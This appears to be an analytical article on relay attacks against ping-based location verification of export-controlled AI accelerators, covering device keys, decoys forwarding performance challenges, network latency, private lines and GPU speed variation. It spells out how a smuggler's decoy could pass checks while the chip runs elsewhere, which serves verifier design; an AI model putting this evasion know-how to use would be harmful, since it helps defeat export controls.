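# Relay attacks on performance challenges for AI chips: forwarding a test from a decoy to a distant accelerator

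## What does a performance challenge test, and how can a decoy pass it by forwarding it?

An AI accelerator is a chip specialised for the arithmetic behind large AI models, such as Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) for data centres. The United States has restricted exports of the most capable accelerators to China and some other countries since 2022, but smugglers have kept moving them. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) gives one estimate of more than 450,000 chips smuggled into China during 2024 and 2025. Location verification means checking where a chip is after it has been sold. An inspector can visit the data centre and read serial numbers, but it is cheaper to send the chip a message over the internet and time the answer.

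Most writers call the timing approach ping-based or delay-based location verification. Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who with two colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared five kinds of method. They found only physical inspections and ping-based verification to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and in their simulations inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based verification did. Nvidia is also putting the timing approach into use. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it will require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026),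 the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs and uses communication delay, along with other server data, to assess whether chips are at their authorised sites.

### Timing a signed reply

The usual starting point is *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which Brass and Aarne wrote in 2024 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The verifier, who sends the challenges and times the replies, sets up landmarks, which are trusted servers at known locations. The manufacturer puts a unique secret signing key, called a device key, into each chip. To check a chip, a landmark sends it a nonce, a random number used only once, and starts a clock. The chip signs the nonce with its device key and returns the signature, and the landmark stops the clock when the signature arrives. Only a holder of the key can make that signature, and nobody can make it in advance because nobody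 knows the nonce until the landmark sends it.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, roughly two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. The round-trip time (RTT), from the sending of the nonce to the arrival of the reply, therefore puts a ceiling on the distance:

distance ≤ 100 km × RTT in milliseconds

The factor is 100 rather than 200 because the signal travels the distance twice. Time the chip spends signing only raises the upper limit, so the limit still holds if the verifier ignores that time.

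IAPS illustrates the rule with a landmark in Osaka. Messages between Osaka and a data centre in Tokyo take 4.665 milliseconds each way on average, so a chip that responds that fast is at most 933 kilometres from Osaka. If the buyer has resold the chip to a company in Shanghai, the one-way time is 24.24 milliseconds and the maximum distance rises to 4,848 kilometres. The verifier then cannot rule out that the chip is in China and has a reason to investigate.

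The maximum distance depends on the assumed signal speed. Light in a vacuum covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and an adversary with a radio or laser link might get some way towards that speed. At the vacuum speed, the Tokyo chip's limit rises from 933 kilometres to about 1,400, just enough to reach Shanghai. IAPS mentions this stricter assumption as an option but expects that honest chips would often fail to confirm their location under it, perhaps more than half the time.

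*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes round-trip time (RTT) as one-sided evidence, because whoever runs the machine can add delay but cannot push the RTT below the real travel time. A fast reply therefore means that the signer is near, while a slow one may mean distance, congestion, or deliberate delay. The test only sets a maximum distance. As Erich Grunewald of IAPS says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, officials "can rule out that the chip is further away".

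A later design document with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, turns the idea into a seven-step procedure. It names no authors but draws on interviews with seven professors. The landmarks first ping one another to measure how delay relates to distance in their region. The chip then identifies itself with a certificate from its manufacturer, and several landmarks ping it, typically twenty times each. Each landmark keeps only its shortest RTT, the one least affected by congestion, and the landmarks combine their distance estimates to find the region where the chip could be. Odd results count against the owner only if they form a consistent pattern over hours or days.

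In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) estimate that the firmware work would cost under $1 million and the landmark network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They note that a rudimentary version already works on H100s.

### Why the device key is weak evidence by itself

The procedure locates whatever did the signing. That is the accelerator if the device key exists only inside it, but if someone has copied the key, the signer could be another device.

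The IAPS report requires that the chip keep its key secret from adversaries. It concentrates on the geolocation half of the problem and leaves "numerous open questions" about the cryptographic half to future research. The attacks it analyses target the timing measurement. An adversary can add delay, reduce it by renting private fibre, do either for only some landmarks, or take over the landmarks themselves. Two years later, Avellar and Grunewald list much the same evasions and also omit a copied key.

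Sources differ on how hard it is to copy a chip's key. James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, writes in AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that, according to Nvidia's documents, the key is on the die, the piece of silicon itself, where it is "very small and difficult to remove". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats extraction of the key as the main security problem for this kind of scheme, since other chips could then impersonate the registered one, and says it is unclear how well the H100's key is secured. Tee and Happel (2026) are more pessimistic in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. A smuggler has unlimited physical access to the chip, and they cite Nvidia's white paper for the point that Confidential Compute, the security system the key belongs to,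 is not meant to withstand advanced attacks by someone with such access.

These positions are compatible, since Petrie addresses how hard it is to steal the key and Tee and Happel address whether it is possible. Neither source reports that anyone has done it. Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler would have to repeat the work for every chip he wants to move. Still, if a verifier relies on the key alone, the whole scheme depends on the key staying secret while the chip is held by the person with the most reason to steal it.

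If the bet fails, a cheap decoy device can stay at the declared site, hold the device key and answer the landmarks while the accelerator works somewhere else. Tee and Happel describe this attack. The decoy really is at the declared site, so it can reply quickly without faking the timing, and its signatures are valid.

The later design document claims that proxies, virtual private networks and artificial delays "cannot defeat the verification system", because they typically add delay. This is true as long as the key stays in the chip, since every nonce must then reach the chip, wherever it is, and a proxy can only lengthen the trip. But if a decoy holds the key, it can answer the nonce itself without forwarding it to the chip. The document discusses a related problem elsewhere. Most GPUs cannot run the verification protocol themselves, so an ordinary processor (CPU) in the same server runs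 it for them. The design has to prevent that CPU from copying the GPU's credentials or using them remotely, since doing either would make the CPU a decoy.

### Adding a performance challenge

Smugglers have allegedly already used a cruder decoy. Avellar and Grunewald describe the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, whom prosecutors accuse of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme included non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to show inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works, and mention a cryptographic check of a powered-on chip as stronger evidence than a serial number. A dummy server would fail that check because it cannot sign anything, but a decoy with the device key would pass.

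A performance challenge is meant to test whether a device has the computing power that a decoy lacks. The verifier sends a nonce and a computation that depends on it, sized so that only a full working accelerator should finish before the deadline. The verifier then either repeats the work on its own accelerator or picks a computation whose answer takes little computation to check. A weak device working alone would miss the deadline. An H100 can do about a quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, and a device with a thousandth of that speed would need over a quarter of an hour for a job that takes the H100 one second.

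Neither of the two location verification designs contains such a test. The nearest published scheme seems to be Tee and Happel's, although its purpose is different. Their server sends the chip a seed, and the chip runs a program that takes about 2.9 seconds on an Nvidia H200. The output depends on both the seed and the chip's hardware fingerprint, which comes from tiny manufacturing differences. The seed has to be fresh and unpredictable, or an adversary could record the answers, move the chip and replay the recording. A performance challenge needs a nonce for the same reason.

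Tee and Happel also spell out what happens to the timing. The verifier no longer measures travel alone:

response time = RTT + computation time

To calculate distance from the response time, the verifier must subtract the computation time. To be safe, it must subtract the shortest time an adversary could achieve, which may be less than an honest chip needs. Tee and Happel warn that if the running time varies between runs, the variation can hide extra travel time, and that if an adversary can optimise the program or overclock the hardware, it can use the time saved for travel. The slack is the gap between the deadline and the fastest time in which an adversary's hardware can compute the answer.

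A timing allowance that is small relative to the computation can correspond to a large distance. One per cent of 2.9 seconds is 29 milliseconds, and by the 100-kilometre rule, 29 milliseconds of round trip correspond to 2,900 kilometres. A performance challenge alone therefore gives only a rough location for the computing power it tests. An ordinary ping is precise about location but doesn't test computing power, so a verifier would naturally want to run both and combine the results, which the relay attack exploits.

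### The relay, message by message

In a relay attack, the decoy passes a test by forwarding it to another device and returning that device's answer. The ordinary ping needs no forwarding, since the decoy holds the key and can sign by itself. The performance challenge goes as follows:

1. A landmark sends a nonce to the declared site and starts its clock.
2. The decoy receives the nonce and forwards it to the remote accelerator, the real chip at its undeclared location.
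3. The remote accelerator computes the answer from the nonce.
4. The remote accelerator sends the answer back to the decoy.
5. The decoy signs the nonce and the answer together with the device key, and sends the result to the landmark.
6. The landmark stops its clock, and the verifier checks the signature, the answer and the elapsed time.

The verifier sees the outgoing message in step 1 and the reply in step 5, and both have the same content as in an honest exchange. The answer is correct because a real accelerator computed it, and the signature is valid because the decoy has the real device key. Requiring the signature to cover the answer does not help, since the decoy signs after receiving the answer. Encrypting the nonce so that only a holder of the device key can read it would not help either, because the decoy has that key.

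What remains is time. The relay adds a leg between decoy and remote accelerator, and the extra time that this leg causes, forwarding included, is the relay delay. The attack succeeds when

RTT to the decoy + relay delay ≤ slack

An honest chip at the same site has the same RTT as a forwarding decoy but no relay delay. To pass the performance challenge, the decoy therefore has to make room for the extra network travel, which takes 20 milliseconds if the real chip is 2,000 kilometres of fibre away. This is much easier than passing alone, which would require the decoy to make up a factor of a thousand in speed.

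The attack rests on several assumptions, and they are not equally safe.

A relay requires one party to control both the decoy and the remote accelerator. This is normal in smuggling, where the firm that declared the chip in one country arranged for it to run in another, or works with whoever did. The remote accelerator's operator therefore cooperates and can keep it ready for the nonce.

The attack depends on the key working in the decoy. I would not assume that it does, because there is little public evidence for it.

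If the key cannot leave the chip, the decoy must also forward the ordinary ping, which involves no long computation to mask the extra travel time.

The relay also needs a real accelerator that is online and free when the nonce arrives. A chip in the middle of a training run would have to interrupt it, and a connection that drops at the wrong moment would make the decoy miss the deadline. The accelerator doesn't have to be the registered chip unless the challenge also tests for a hardware fingerprint. An ordinary computation has the same answer on every working chip of the same model, so any accelerator that is fast enough can do it.

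Alpay and Alpay describe the reverse relay, in which the controlled chip receives the challenge and forwards it to a compliant machine elsewhere. They conclude that network measurement alone "remains vulnerable to relays". However, if the challenge must first reach a distant chip, that trip uses up time before any forwarding begins. A relay that first receives the challenge at the chip's expected location is therefore a greater threat to a timing test.

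### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A fast signed ping is evidence that the key is at the declared site, to within the distance the RTT allows. A correct answer before the deadline is evidence that an accelerator exists and that whoever holds the key can call on it quickly. These results place the accelerator at the site only if the computation took place where the key is. The tests check that only to the extent that the slack in the deadline is too small for the challenge to be forwarded to a distant accelerator and the answer returned.

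| What is at the declared site | Serial number, by eye | Timed signed ping | Performance challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy server with copied labels | may pass | fails | fails |
| Decoy working alone | depends on its casing | passes | fails |
| Decoy with a remote accelerator | depends on its casing | passes | passes if the relay delay fits in the slack |
| The real chip | passes | passes | passes |

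The performance challenge rules out a decoy working alone, so the smuggler has to keep an accelerator connected and available. But it shows only that the accelerator exists somewhere, and the verifier still needs timing to establish that it is at the expected location.

### The chess grandmaster problem

The mathematician John Conway described the same trick in *On Numbers and Games* (1976), where a little girl plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with White against one and Black against the other. She copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game. The grandmasters are therefore playing each other, and the girl is sure of either one win or two draws, even if she doesn't understand chess.

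Thomas Beth and Yvo Desmedt used the story in *Identification Tokens* in 1990 because protocols for proving identity had the same weakness. An impostor who cannot answer the verifier's question forwards it to someone who can, then returns the answer. Cryptographers have mostly been interested in this version, in which the impostor relays an identity.

Conway's game is closer to the performance challenge in that it tests a skill. Each grandmaster has excellent evidence that a strong player is choosing the moves against him, but no evidence that this player is the girl across the board. The decoy is in her position, except that it already has the device key that establishes its identity and needs only the remote accelerator's performance. It also has the advantage that the accelerator is part of the scheme and can stop other work when a nonce arrives, whereas the grandmasters do not know they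 are helping the girl.

Beth and Desmedt proposed timing the replies. If every reply must come after exactly the agreed time, the girl is late, because she needs a moment to carry each move from one board to the other. Distance-bounding protocols, which use timed exchanges to limit how far away the holder of a secret can be, also rely on the time it takes to relay a message. Timing works less well when an honest player's reply time can vary slightly, because the girl's delay may then be mistaken for thinking time.

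## How much delay does forwarding add?

In a relay, the nonce has to get from the decoy to the remote accelerator, and the answer has to come back. If the path between them is L kilometres long and the signal covers v kilometres in a millisecond, then

relay delay = 2L / v + forwarding time + transfer time

Forwarding time is the time the decoy and the equipment at the far end take to receive each message and pass it on. Transfer time is the time needed to put the messages' bits onto the line, which depends on message size and the line's data rate but not on distance. The formula excludes the time for the computation and the signature because an honest chip needs that time too.

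If the challenge is a nonce, the transfer time is tiny. A nonce is typically 32 bytes long. The answer can be just as short, because the accelerator can reduce a result of any size to a digest, a fixed-length string that would almost certainly be different if any part of the result changed. Network addresses and other headers bring each message to about 100 bytes, or 800 bits. A gigabit-per-second line transmits 800 bits in 0.8 microseconds, so the two messages take 1.6 microseconds, about the delay that 160 metres of extra fibre would add to a round trip.

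Alsop (2016) reports a commercial test with packets of this kind. NTT Communications measured its new line between the Tokyo and Singapore stock exchanges with 64-byte packets at one gigabit per second, and the round trip took 63.5 milliseconds. Putting a 64-byte packet onto such a line takes half a microsecond, so packet size explains roughly one part in 60,000 of the total. (Forcing the relay to carry gigabytes would be another matter.)

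Forwarding time is harder to estimate because it depends on the equipment. An ordinary computer can usually pass on a small message in well under a millisecond, and specialised network hardware needs only microseconds. Distance therefore accounts for nearly all of the relay delay once the accelerator is a few hundred kilometres away. Signals in glass fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the distance term for the round trip is L/100 milliseconds. At the speed of light in a vacuum, it is L/150 milliseconds.

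| Path length | Added delay in glass fibre | Added delay at vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 0.01 ms | 0.007 ms |
| 10 km | 0.1 ms | 0.07 ms |
| 100 km | 1 ms | 0.7 ms |
| 1,000 km | 10 ms | 6.7 ms |
| 3,000 km | 30 ms | 20 ms |
| 10,000 km | 100 ms | 67 ms |

For an accelerator in the next building, the forwarding time could easily exceed the travel time. The longest distance in the table, 10,000 kilometres of fibre, adds a tenth of a second. That is a long delay for a network but a small one for a heavy computation, and it would lengthen Tee and Happel's 2.9-second program by 3.4 per cent.

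### Why real paths are slower

The table uses cable length, which can be much longer than the distance on a map. IAPS traced a packet from Moscow to New York that went through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki. Moscow and New York are about 7,500 kilometres apart, but the packet travelled 11,050 kilometres. In fibre, the extra 3,550 kilometres add about 35 milliseconds to a round trip. Such detours arise because internet routes depend on network operators' commercial arrangements and the cables they can access, which may not include the shortest path.

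A large operator can have the same problem inside its own network. In *Australia East to Japan East Latency*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, a customer complained that a round trip between Sydney and Tokyo took 162 milliseconds on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, compared with 105 on the customer's existing private network. Azure appeared to be sending the traffic through Hong Kong, with one leg taking 118 milliseconds and the other 45. Microsoft now publishes a median of 103 to 104 milliseconds for the pair, so the detour seems to be gone. A verifier therefore can't assume that geography will keep a slow route slow, since an operator can cut almost 60 milliseconds from the round trip without moving either end.

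The most extreme case in the IAPS report is Seoul to Shanghai, with an average RTT of about 356 milliseconds. A straight fibre between the two cities would give an RTT of 9 milliseconds. Seoul to Bratislava takes about as long (349 milliseconds), although Bratislava is some nine times further away. IAPS does not give the route, but a detour through North America would explain much of the difference, since Microsoft's median RTT between Seoul and California alone is 130 milliseconds.

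Equipment and congestion add delay beyond that caused by detours, though perhaps less than expected. Hatsnet's *Taipei, Taiwan → Tokyo, Japan RTT* lists 50 pings from 20 October 2026, over a distance of 2,101 kilometres. The average was 32.2 milliseconds and the fastest 30.9, against a minimum of 20.6 for a straight fibre. Congestion usually varies from one ping to the next, so it probably accounts for little more than the 1.3 milliseconds between the fastest ping and the average. Even the fastest ping took about 10 milliseconds longer than the straight-fibre minimum, and that difference must come mostly from the length of the cable and the equipment along it. If the cable is a third longer than the straight line, one of Hatsnet's reference values, the extra length explains about 7 of those 10 milliseconds.

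### One way or round trip?

IAPS gives one-way latencies to Osaka of 4.665 milliseconds from Tokyo and 24.24 from Shanghai, but these may be round-trip times. The figures come from WonderNetwork, a company that measures delays between its own servers. According to WonderNetwork's *Global Ping Statistics Gdansk and Shanghai*, the company sends 30 pings with the standard Unix tool, which reports round-trip times. Unless IAPS halved the published numbers, it mislabelled them, and its maximum distances are twice as large as they should be.

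Halving is much more likely. Tokyo and Osaka are about 400 kilometres apart, and a round trip of 4.665 milliseconds would allow at most 467 kilometres of fibre in each direction, which is less than the length of the railway between them (over 500 kilometres). Microsoft measures 12 milliseconds between its Tokyo and Osaka data centres, which fits a round trip of 9.33 milliseconds far better than one of 4.665. The round-trip times to compare with other sources are therefore 9.33 milliseconds for Tokyo–Osaka and 48.48 for Shanghai–Osaka. The Seoul figure needs no doubling, since IAPS states it as an RTT.

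### What a private line changes

A smuggler can bypass the public internet by leasing dark fibre, which is cable that an operator has laid but does not use, and connecting his own equipment at both ends. The signal then avoids congestion from other traffic and most of the routing equipment, but it still has to follow the cable's route.

IAPS estimates that a single strand costs $100 to $1,500 per mile per month. For a line from Kaliningrad to Gdańsk, about 100 kilometres away, that comes to $7,800 to $117,000 a month. IAPS calls these gross estimates. It adds that many likely adversaries probably already have access to some dark fibre, so the extra traffic would cost them almost nothing.

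Research on locating computers by delay has mostly assumed that this problem does not arise. IAPS quotes Gondree and Peterson, whose 2013 method assumes that no private network much better than the internet connects the remote sites. They concede that providers renting dark fibre may undermine this assumption. IAPS found no published calculation of how much time an adversary could save.

Telecom services for financial traders, who pay for shorter delays, give a rough answer. Colt (2017) advertised a round trip of about 29 milliseconds between the Hong Kong and Singapore exchanges, where Microsoft's median is 36. FIA's *McKay Brothers extends low-latency connectivity to Shanghai, Hong Kong* (2019) describes a service from Tokyo that combines microwave radio with fibre. Its round trip takes less than 22.86 milliseconds to Shanghai and less than 39.83 to Hong Kong. Areapac's *Líneas Dedicadas*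 lists 21 milliseconds for the Seoul–Shanghai route. This is the vendor's own figure, but even if it is wrong by half, the line is more than ten times faster than the detour IAPS found.

Over long distances the savings can exceed 100 milliseconds. According to A-Team Insight's *Avelacom Enhances Network Latency Between Europe and East Asia*, the network provider Avelacom offers a London–Shanghai round trip of under 125 milliseconds. WonderNetwork's pings from Gdańsk to Shanghai in April 2025 averaged 267 milliseconds, although Gdańsk is over 1,000 kilometres closer to Shanghai than London is.

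The next table compares round-trip times between places where a buyer might declare a chip and places in or near China where it might run. Microsoft's figures here do not include mainland China, so the table uses Hong Kong to represent southern China. Areapac quotes another 2.4 milliseconds for the round trip between Hong Kong and neighbouring Guangdong. The fibre minimum assumes a straight cable.

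| Route | Distance | Fibre minimum | General-purpose network | Private line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taipei–Hong Kong | 800 km | 8 ms | 15.3 ms (Hatsnet) | |
| Seoul–Shanghai | 900 km | 9 ms | 356 ms (IAPS) | 21 ms (Areapac) |
| Osaka–Shanghai | 1,400 km | 14 ms | 48.5 ms (IAPS, doubled) | |
| Tokyo–Shanghai | 1,800 km | 18 ms | | under 22.9 ms (FIA) |
| Seoul–Hong Kong | 2,100 km | 21 ms | 41 ms (Microsoft) | |
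| Kuala Lumpur–Hong Kong | 2,500 km | 25 ms | 35 ms (Microsoft) | |
| Singapore–Hong Kong | 2,600 km | 26 ms | 36 ms (Microsoft) | 29 ms (Colt) |
| Tokyo–Hong Kong | 2,900 km | 29 ms | 53 ms (Microsoft) | under 39.9 ms (FIA) |
| Dubai–Hong Kong | 6,000 km | 60 ms | 112–113 ms (Microsoft) | |

Most of the general-purpose routes take 1.4 to 2 times the fibre minimum, while the traders' private lines take 1.1 to 1.4 times. Switching to a private line saves 7 milliseconds on a route that was already good, such as Singapore–Hong Kong, and over 300 milliseconds on a very bad one. A verifier who set a deadline by pinging Shanghai from Seoul over the public internet would greatly overestimate the relay delay.

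IAPS suggests that route-tracing tools, providers' logs and cooperation with internet exchanges could expose unusual paths. This approach works best when the chip replies directly to the landmark. In a relay, a trace from the landmark would show a normal route to the declared site, because the decoy there receives the test before forwarding it to the accelerator. Logs from the site's own provider might still show the forwarded messages, but only if they travel over its network.

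### Links that are faster than glass

Even on a direct cable the glass itself slows the signal, and several technologies avoid most of that loss.

Microwave radio travels through air almost as fast as light in a vacuum. It needs a chain of towers within sight of one another, so it works over land and across narrow water but not across an open sea, which is presumably why the McKay service to Shanghai combines it with fibre. That service's round trip is still longer than the 18 milliseconds a straight glass cable would need, and nearly twice the 11.7 milliseconds light would need in a vacuum. Microwave links carry much less data than fibre, but enough for a relay that only has to carry a nonce and a digest.

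Hollow-core fibre guides light through a channel of air or gas. TechSpot reports that light travels about 1.5 times faster this way than in glass, and gives the manufacturer YOFC's figure of 31 per cent lower latency. In a field trial in Madrid, described in Lightwave's *Hollow Core Fiber*, the round trip over a 1.386-kilometre link was 4.287 microseconds shorter than in conventional fibre. The L/100 rule gives a round trip of 13.86 microseconds for glass, so the saving was about 31 per cent, in line with YOFC's figure.

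The longest commercial hollow-core links are in the region that matters most for chip smuggling. In November 2025, China Comservice (2025) completed a 110-kilometre cable between Dongguan, in Guangdong, and Hong Kong, using hollow-core fibre for 100 kilometres of it. It announced a latency of 0.93 milliseconds without saying whether this was one way or round trip. Hollow-core fibre is faster than ordinary glass, which would take only 0.55 milliseconds one way and at least 1.1 for the round trip, so the figure must be for the round trip. The cable therefore already breaks the usual distance rule, because a verifier who assumed glass would conclude from 0.93 milliseconds that the path was at most 93 kilometres long.

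In 2026 YOFC, China Telecom and the equipment maker Dekoli sent data over 206.5 kilometres of hollow-core fibre without regenerating the signal. But long links are still rare. In *Hollow-core fiber won't hit cost parity for a decade* (Kendall, 2026), Ahmed Ali of the analyst firm CRU Group says that the longer links are typically trials. Publicly known builds mostly run for 10 to 40 kilometres. The fibre costs $3,000 to $5,000 per kilometre, in part because the manufacturing yield is only about 10 per cent, and Ali does not expect it to become as cheap as standard fibre within ten years.

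About 1,200 kilometres of Microsoft's hollow-core fibre carry live cloud traffic, according to TechSpot, and the company plans to deploy 15,000 kilometres. It has also brought in the glass companies Corning and Heraeus to expand production. In the laboratory, Hong, Ali and colleagues sent signals up to 11,154 kilometres by passing them repeatedly around a loop of about 360 kilometres (*Real-Time, Fully-Loaded C-band, Low-Latency, Long-Haul Transmission over Hollow-Core Fiber*, 2025).

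A smuggler would gain little by buying his own hollow-core fibre. A thousand kilometres of it would cost $3 million to $5 million, excluding installation, and would cut the relay delay by 3.3 milliseconds. He seems more likely to rent time on a cable that a telecom company had built for other customers, and those cables are short for now.

Satellites can also pass signals to one another by laser, in a near-perfect vacuum. SpaceX's Starlink network already carries customer traffic this way, though it has no licence to operate in mainland China. With satellites at an altitude of 500 kilometres, sending the signal up and back down adds at least 1,000 kilometres to each one-way trip, and the path between the satellites is slightly longer than the path on the ground. Even with a satellite directly above each end, this route is faster than a straight glass cable only beyond about 2,400 kilometres.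 Over 10,000 kilometres, the round trip would take about 79 milliseconds instead of 100. IAPS considers laser and radio links plausible for a determined adversary, but notes that switching between fibre and another medium takes time and might cancel the gain.

### Which speed should the verifier assume?

A careful verifier should assume that signals on the relay leg travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. This is the only one of these limits that no future cable or satellite can exceed, and the Dongguan cable already exceeds the limit for glass.

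The drawback IAPS sees in this assumption for the ordinary ping, that honest chips would often fail, does not apply here. An honest chip never sends anything over the relay leg, so the assumed speed of that leg cannot make it fail a deadline that the verifier has already set. What changes is how much the verifier can conclude from a pass. By the condition for a successful relay,

distance to the remote accelerator ≤ 150 km × (slack − RTT to the decoy), with times in milliseconds

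If 20 milliseconds remain for the relay, the verifier can rule out any accelerator more than 2,000 kilometres from the declared site, assuming signals travel at the speed of light in glass, or more than 3,000 kilometres, assuming the speed of light in a vacuum. The RTT in the formula has to be the shortest the decoy could achieve. If the verifier subtracted the measured ping instead, the decoy could answer pings slowly and cause the verifier to underestimate the time available for forwarding.

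The strict assumption requires a tighter deadline when the verifier wants to exclude a particular city. To rule out Shanghai for a chip registered in Tokyo, the verifier must leave less than 11.7 milliseconds for the relay. The glass figure would raise that limit to 17.6 milliseconds. With the tighter deadline, a chip that really is in Tokyo might fail because of jitter. Prices and measured delays on private lines are still useful for judging what a smuggler is likely to achieve, but they cannot prove that a smuggler is unable to do better.

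In the IAPS example, a decoy in Tokyo would answer the ping from Osaka in 9.33 milliseconds, just as an honest chip would, even if the accelerator was in Shanghai. Forwarding the performance challenge to Shanghai would add at least 11.7 milliseconds, or about 23 milliseconds on a line as fast as the one traders could buy in 2019. If the computation runs for 2.9 seconds, the verifier has to detect a delay of 0.4 to 0.8 per cent of that time.

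## How tight can the deadline be before honest chips start to fail it?

The verifier can detect a relay from Tokyo to Shanghai only if honest response times vary by less than the delay the relay adds. An honest chip will sometimes reply late because the network is busy or the server is hot, and any extra time the verifier allows for this is also available to a relay.

Both parts of an honest response time, the network delay and the computing time, can vary. The time available to a relay also has two parts:

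time for the relay = allowance for honest variation + head start

The allowance is the time between a typical honest chip's reply at the declared site and the deadline. The head start is the time the remote accelerator saves if it computes faster than that chip. Their sum is the slack minus the RTT to the decoy, so this is the earlier condition for a successful relay, rewritten.

### Network jitter

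On a good wired path, most replies arrive within a few milliseconds of one another. In Hatsnet's 50 pings between Taipei and Tokyo, the average was 1.3 milliseconds above the fastest. In *Day in the Life of RIPE Atlas* (2025), which uses hourly pings from a worldwide network of small measuring devices, the average round-trip times from five countries stayed stable over the day studied. But averages don't show the occasional very late reply.

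A change of route can do more harm than jitter because it lasts. Azure's detour, for example, added almost 60 milliseconds. If the verifier had set its deadline based on the direct route, an honest chip behind a detour like that would fail every test until the operator fixed the routing.

Delays inside a data centre are usually short, but a few can be much longer. Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, timed AllReduce operations on Nvidia H200s at Meta. In an AllReduce, a group of GPUs adds up its results and every member receives the total. Across eight servers, the time fluctuated by milliseconds, and the slowest runs took up to ten times the mean. These figures overstate the problem for a location test, because a reply to a landmark doesn't have to wait for the slowest member of a group, as an AllReduce does. But they are a reason not to assume that delays cluster closely around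 their average.

### Why chips of one model differ in speed

Computing time is the bigger problem. Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022), in *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, ran the same programs on more than 90 per cent of the GPUs in five large clusters and collected over 18,800 hours of data. In matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI models, computing time typically differed by 7 to 9 per cent between chips of the same model in the same cluster. That range excludes outliers, the worst of which took about 1.5 times as long as the median chip. The differences changed little with the time of day or the day of the week, so a slow chip tended to stay slow.

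Chips of the same model run at different speeds mainly because of how GPUs manage power. Each model has a power limit, and a chip that reaches it lowers its clock frequency. Because of small manufacturing differences, some chips need more power than others at the same frequency, so they reach the limit sooner and slow down more. Heat has a similar effect. In one cluster that Sinha and colleagues tested, the GPUs had a maximum frequency of 1,530 megahertz but ran at 1,300 to 1,440 under load.

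Newer chips still show these differences. Golden and colleagues timed matrix multiplication on more than 20,000 GPUs, from the V100 of 2017 to the H200. Times on chips of the same type differed by 1.6 to 14 per cent, depending on the model and the cluster. On a single typical GPU, times varied by 1 to 6.5 per cent over 1,000 runs of the same multiplication. Heat limits accounted for 76 per cent of the frequency changes they recorded. Wawdhane, Kumar and Das (2026), in *GEM*, ran a language model on each of 128 Nvidia L40s, and the fastest processed 27.7 per cent more text than the slowest. Even among the eight GPUs of a single server, the gap was 7.7 per cent and persisted for a week.

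*ClusterBench* (2026) has the most useful results for a verifier, from repeated tests at a computing centre in Erlangen, Germany. Over nine months, the speed of 304 A100s at matrix multiplication varied by less than 5 per cent. The study also tested a memory-bound program, whose speed depends on how fast the chip can read and write memory rather than how fast it can calculate. That program's speed varied by less than 0.05 per cent, and the H100, H200 and A40 were equally steady. A memory-bound program doesn't push the chip to its power limit, so the clock never has to slow down.

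A verifier could therefore set a much tighter deadline by choosing a memory-bound challenge. However, each measurement behind the 0.05 per cent figure is an average over at least ten minutes, and a single run of a few seconds probably varies more. The figure also covers only the 5th to 95th percentiles, so it leaves out the slowest 5 per cent of results, which are the most likely to cause false alarms.

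A memory-bound challenge is also a weaker test of performance. The H100s in Erlangen read memory about five times as fast as the best server processor there. A decoy working alone on such a processor would need about 15 seconds for a job that takes the H100 2.9 seconds, so it would still fail by a wide margin. But the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under the export rules, could pass because it has more memory bandwidth than an H100, even though it has only about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed.

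### Differences that honest owners cause

Owners also slow their chips on purpose to save power. Richart, Paolini and colleagues (2026), in *Green500*, tested an H100 cluster at the Swiss university EPFL under different power limits. Lowering the limit from 700 watts to 450 reduced performance by 11 per cent and energy consumption by 20 per cent, a trade-off many owners would welcome. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes the same choice for a cluster of around 83,000 GB200s, where a limit of 80 per cent of the rated power gave the best performance for the power available. A verifier that bases its deadline on a chip running at full power would fail these owners, unless it required them to lift the limit during the test.

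The EPFL team also found faults in honest machines. It ran a standard benchmark 40 times in a row on each server, and several slowed down markedly after two or three runs because their thermal pads, which carry heat away from the GPU, were defective. The servers recovered after the vendor replaced the pads, although another server developed the problem later. Before the repair, these chips might have passed a single challenge and failed the next few.

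Other work running on the chip also slows its answer. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, sent timed challenges to T4 and H100 GPUs while they were running language models, and larger models generally caused longer delays. Monfared and colleagues want to use this delay to detect whether a chip is busy, but in a location test it is noise. The verifier could wait to send the nonce until the chip has finished or paused its work and reported that it is ready, though a smuggler could use the same wait to free the remote accelerator.

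The experiments also show that some kinds of challenge are useless for this purpose because they don't require a fixed amount of work. One is a search puzzle like those in Bitcoin mining, where the chip tries random inputs until one works. The solving time follows an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. If such a puzzle took 2.9 seconds on average, the verifier would need about 336,000 runs, or 11 days of computing, to reduce the uncertainty of the average to 5 milliseconds.

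### How many kilometres fit into the variation?

Every millisecond of slack beyond the RTT to the decoy leaves time to relay the challenge over about 100 kilometres of glass fibre and return the answer. The next table applies this rule and the measured differences to a 2.9-second computation. It assumes that the challenge varies as much as the programs in those tests did.

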